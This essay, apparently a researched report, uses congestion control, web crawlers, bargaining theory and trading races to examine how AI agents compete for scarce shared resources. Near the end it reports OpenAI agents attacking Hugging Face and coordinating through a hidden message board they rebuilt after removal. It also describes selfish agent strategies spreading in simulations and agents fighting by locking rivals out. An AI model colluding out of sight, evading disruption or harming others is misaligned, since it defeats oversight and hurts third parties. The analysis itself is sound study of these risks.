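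On fast links with long delays, the harm stayed about the same. With the third version, a long CUBIC transfer also took about as long as before to recover from an interruption by four short BBR transfers. Zeynali, Weyulu and colleagues (2024) found in *BBRv3 in the public Internet* that a single BBR connection competing with five CUBIC connections could take more than 99% of the bandwidth when the network was set to warn senders explicitly about congestion.

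Even so, BBR may never replace CUBIC. In *Are we heading towards a BBR-dominant Internet?*, Mishra, Tiu and Leong (2022) predict a lasting mixture of the two, because BBR's advantage shrinks as more senders adopt it. Suppose ten connections share a link, and those using BBR always take 40% of it in total, however many there are. The first to adopt BBR gets 40%, and the other nine get 6.7% each. Once four have adopted it, each of the ten gets 10%. A fifth connection would drop to 8% by switching, so the mixture of four BBR and six CUBIC connections is a Nash equilibrium.

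The prediction assumes that connections have similar delays and that websites care mainly about speed. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2024) later measured 20,000 popular websites in *Keeping an Eye on Congestion Control in the Wild with Nebby* and found that BBR's share had shrunk between 2019 and 2023, with some sites going back to CUBIC. This fits the prediction, though the measurements don't show why the sites switched.

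### Why the internet has not collapsed

The internet suffered a series of "congestion collapses" in 1986, which led to the first congestion-control algorithm. Mishra, Tiu and Leong think it has probably avoided another collapse because most senders have used well-understood methods that slow transmission when packets are lost.

Brown, Kothari and colleagues (2023), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying About CCA Contention*, suggest instead that congestion control algorithms seldom compete. Two connections compete only if they share part of a route, that part is the bottleneck, and their packets wait in the same queue. Many internet providers add capacity before links between networks are more than 60% to 70% full. They also limit each customer's traffic and keep it separate from other customers'. Most transfers are too short for the algorithm to matter, and a video stream needs only a limited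 amount of bandwidth, however much is available.

Brown and colleagues checked this against a month of public speed-test data. Of the 4,133 connections with enough data to analyse, all but 35 were either on a mobile network, which separates users, or limited by the sending or receiving device. They still call their explanation a hypothesis, because such data can't show what a more aggressive algorithm would have obtained.

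Large companies' self-interest may also help. Philip and colleagues describe a détente in which each company treats its competitors' traffic well so that they will treat its own traffic well. Google revised BBR after critical research and bad press, so reputation probably played a part too.

If Brown and colleagues are right, congestion control alone would help AI agents that share scarce processors much less than it helps internet senders. Those senders coexist partly because they have spare capacity and separate queues.

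### Crawlers that ignore a request

Since 1994, websites have used a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages automatically, to stay away from some or all of their pages. A crawler can ignore the file. The arrangement suited both sides while most crawlers belonged to search engines, which sent websites visitors in return.

AI companies send websites far fewer visitors per page crawled than Google does. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, estimated in mid-2025 that Google's crawler fetched about 14 pages for every visitor Google sent to a site. The figure was about 1,700 for OpenAI and more than 70,000 for Anthropic. These ratios may be too high, because some visits from apps don't show where the visitor came from. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest in the issue, since it sells tools for blocking crawlers. Still, a site that gets almost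 nothing in return has little reason to allow a crawler.

Drew DeVault, founder of the code-hosting site SourceHut, described the effect in *Please stop externalizing your costs directly into my face* (2025). Crawlers ignored SourceHut's robots.txt file and caused dozens of brief outages a week. Their requests came from tens of thousands of addresses, most of which sent only one, so limiting requests per address didn't help.

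The Wikimedia Foundation reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that bots generated 65% of its most expensive traffic but only 35% of page views. People mostly read popular pages, which Wikimedia stores close to them. Crawlers also fetch obscure pages, which have to come from its main data centres.

*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) followed 130 bots that identified themselves to a university's websites over 40 days. The bots were less likely to obey strict robots.txt instructions than lenient ones, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. Bots that disguise themselves may behave worse.

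Some websites now make each visitor's browser solve a small puzzle before loading a page. Anubis, a popular program for this, came out in January 2025. The cost is unlikely to deter a large company. If each page took a full second of processor time, ten million pages would take about 2,800 hours, or roughly $80 at three cents an hour. The puzzles mainly stop crawlers that can't run the puzzle code.

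In July 2025, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites and tested a system that lets a site charge crawlers for each page. To get a page under this system, a crawler has to prove its identity with a cryptographic signature and pay. A month later, Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of disguising its crawlers to get around such blocks. Perplexity disputed the accusation.

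### When there is no longer enough

Suppose ten agents share a service that can handle 100 requests a minute, and each needs at least 8 a minute to finish any work. With equal shares of 10, every agent can work. If capacity falls to 60, equal shares of 6 are useless to all ten, and no agent loses anything by taking more. Seven agents could still work with 8 each, but the three without a share would lose nothing by sending requests anyway.

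The agents could take turns sitting out, so that each works 70% of the time. This works only if their jobs can wait without missing a deadline and each agent expects to still be there when its turn to work comes.

Scarcity can also give some agents a reason to resist fixing a broken arrangement. In Johnson's experiment with seven agents, two opposing camps could each win about half the time when there were four places. When there was only one place, one camp won 84% of its rounds and would have had little to gain from a fairer system.

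Internet capacity suddenly ran short when many people began working from home in 2020. Philip and colleagues note that European regulators asked online services to lower their sending rates. Over the first year of the pandemic, networks in Europe and the United States also increased the capacity of their connections to one another by up to 20%, according to Brown and colleagues. Regulators needed the cooperation of only a handful of companies because a few large services dominate internet traffic, but they couldn't have asked thousands of AI agents with separate principals in the same way.

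### A side that expects to weaken

Fighting is wasteful, so two sides that know how a fight is likely to end should both prefer a settlement that reflects that outcome. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon examined why states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a settlement would benefit both sides but one of them will later have a reason to break it.

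Suppose agents A and B share a resource that yields 100 units a year for three years. If they fight, each side loses 10 units and the winner takes the whole yield from then on. B has a 70% chance of winning a fight this year but only a 30% chance from next year, because A is about to become stronger.

If B fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 300 − 10 = 200, and A can expect 0.3 × 300 − 10 = 80. Both would do better if B took 70 a year and A took 30, since B would end up with 210 and A with 90.

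But A won't keep to this deal, even if it sincerely promises now to accept 30 a year. Next year, a fight over the remaining 200 would be worth 0.7 × 200 − 10 = 130 to A, while the deal would give it only 60. A will therefore insist on at least 130, which leaves B with at most 70. Even if A lets B have the whole 100 this year, B can't end up with more than 170, so B does better to fight now.

A smaller shift in power does not have to lead to a fight. If B's chance of winning fell only to 60%, B could get 110 from the last two years by fighting then. A could keep the peace by giving up its share of the first year, which would bring B's total to at least 210.

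### Upgrades and copies

For AI agents, fighting could mean colliding on purpose, bidding up prices or locking another agent out of a shared machine. An agent's strength can change overnight if its principal installs a better model or pays for more copies. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of all the copies. With 3 copies against B's 7, A has a 30% chance. If A can run 16 copies tomorrow, its chance rises to about 70%, as in the example above.

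B could restore the balance by running 37 copies, but A could then add more. Each round of copying would use up computing power that both sides could have spent on their own work.

Copies are also easy to hide. B may attack because it fears an upgrade that A isn't planning, and A can't easily prove that no upgrade is coming. Even an upgrade with no hostile purpose can unsettle a deal. The contract may still bind the principal, but an agent's record of keeping agreements is weaker evidence of how it will behave once a different model is running it.

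AI agents may also have ways to commit themselves that states lack. An operator can cap the number of copies on its machines or require both sides to keep running the versions that made the agreement. A could also leave a deposit with a third party. Breaking the deal would gain A 70 over the last two years, so losing a deposit of more than 70 would make that unprofitable. All of these methods need an enforcer that A can't overpower or evade once A becomes stronger.

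### Racing to be first

When a prize goes to whoever arrives first, traders can spend heavily on speed without making the prize any larger. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) studied brief price differences between two investments that follow the same American share index, one traded in Chicago and the other in New York. The typical difference lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from exploiting it hardly changed. Traders had to become faster just to earn what the winners had earned in 2005.

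A similar race developed on Ethereum, a public ledger that records transactions in groups called blocks. The producer of a block decides the order of its transactions. *Flash Boys 2.0* (Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2019) describes trading bots that looked for price differences between exchanges on the ledger. Only the first bot to trade could profit, so the bots offered block producers higher fees for an earlier place. They could see one another's offers and kept raising their own. Daian and colleagues call these contests priority gas auctions, after "gas", Ethereum's measure of computing work. A losing bot could still pay a fee, because its failed trade could be included in the block.

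Suppose the price difference is worth 100, and a failed trade costs a quarter of the fee offered. If the bidding stops with one bot at 80 and the other at 78, the winner gains 20 and the loser pays 19.5, so together they keep 0.5 of the 100. But the losing bot has a reason to keep bidding, because even winning with a bid of 110 would lose it only 10, less than the 19.5 it pays if it stops at 78.

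In January 2021, the research organisation Flashbots introduced a private channel for sealed bids. Bots sent their trades and bids directly to block producers, who included only the winning trades. A losing bot paid nothing, and a bot could no longer raise its bid in response to another's.

Since Ethereum changed its block production process in 2022, specialised companies called builders have assembled most blocks and bid against one another to have theirs chosen. This auction supplied about 90% of blocks between October 2023 and March 2024, and three builders produced 80% of those, according to *Who Wins Ethereum Block Building Auctions and Why?* (Öz, Sui and colleagues, 2024). *Decentralization of Ethereum's Builder Market* (Yang, Nayak and Zhang, 2025) puts the top two builders' share at more than 85%.

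Öz and colleagues trace part of this concentration to private deals. Some traders send their transactions only to certain builders, which helps those builders put together more valuable blocks. New builders need these transactions to win blocks, but traders prefer builders that already win often.

Waste has also returned on some cheaper networks that run on top of Ethereum. In *MEV and the Limits of Scaling* (2025), Flashbots reported that bots searching for trades used more than half the computing capacity of several leading networks but paid a much smaller share of the fees. A failed attempt costs so little on these networks that a bot can keep trying, as the agents in Anthropic's job-queue experiment did. Flashbots develops auction systems that compete with this approach, so it has an interest in the finding.

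Budish and colleagues proposed a different remedy for stock exchanges. An exchange would collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them all together at one price. Being a millisecond faster would seldom help a trader, so traders would compete on price instead of speed.

### Copying the winner

In the public goods game that Willis and colleagues simulated, contributions are doubled and shared equally among all players. If half of a group of 64 contribute one unit each, every contributor ends the round with 1 unit and every free-rider with 2, because free-riders also keep the unit they didn't contribute. Users who copy the highest earners will therefore choose free-riders. Once everyone has done so, each gets only 1 unit, although each would have had 2 if everyone had contributed.

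GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies spread furthest in groups of 64, where they made up 65% of the population by the end. Yet in a separate test, groups made up mostly of those strategies earned close to the lowest possible total. The strategies did well only while enough other agents contributed. How strongly users favoured higher earners affected the results, but larger groups still carried a greater risk of a poor outcome.

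Vegas, a congestion control method introduced in 1994, was meant to have shorter delays than its predecessors, and Vegas connections shared links fairly with one another. But they got very little bandwidth when they competed with older, more aggressive methods, so Vegas never caught on. A method can fail even if everyone would benefit from using it, because the first users are worse off until others adopt it too.

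Attempts to remove harmful groups of agents may also favour the most stubborn ones. Anderson makes this argument about the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. They had been coordinating through a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. The incident shows that a group can survive a disruption, but not that repeated disruptions make later groups more persistent. (Training agents to beat rivals can reward similar conduct within a single model.)

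### What the repairs needed

Four of the repairs have been tried in practice, with different side effects.

| Repair | What it needed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Google's revisions of BBR | Independent tests and a company willing to change its software | Harm on fast links with long delays, and from short transfers |
| Blocking or charging crawlers | A gatekeeper that can recognise them | Crawlers that hide their identity |
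| Slower sending and more capacity in 2020 | A few large services that regulators could approach, and money for equipment | The cost of building capacity ahead of demand |
| Sealed bids on Ethereum | A private channel that block producers agreed to use | A market dominated by a few builders |

A network operator can also remove the incentive to be greedy by using fair queueing, which gives each user a separate queue and serves the queues in turn. If A cuts its rate by a tenth and B halves its own, A's extra packets wait in A's queue and B can still get half the link. This works only if the operator controls the bottleneck and counts users correctly. If it gave each connection its own queue instead, A could gain by opening more connections.

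Where no operator can do this, Philip and colleagues propose regular audits. A company would set a minimum standard, such as leaving competing traffic at least 25% of its fair share. It would test its software against that standard, keep the results and promise to fix any violation within a set time, such as 180 days. Willis and colleagues recommend a comparable check for AI agents: before release, developers would run large groups of agents on the same model.

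Such checks can miss harm that occurs only under conditions they don't cover. When Google tested BBR against a single CUBIC connection, BBR seemed to leave it ample bandwidth. Ware and colleagues therefore built a program that searches for the worst conditions. It starts with random combinations of link speed, delay, queue size and number of connections, keeps the most harmful half and recombines them. In a trial on two older algorithms, it needed fewer than 200 experiments to find a case as harmful as the worst in a systematic sweep of 3,500.

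Developers also need a reason to act on test results. Ware and colleagues report that the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, requires the third version of BBR to coexist better with CUBIC before it can become a standard.
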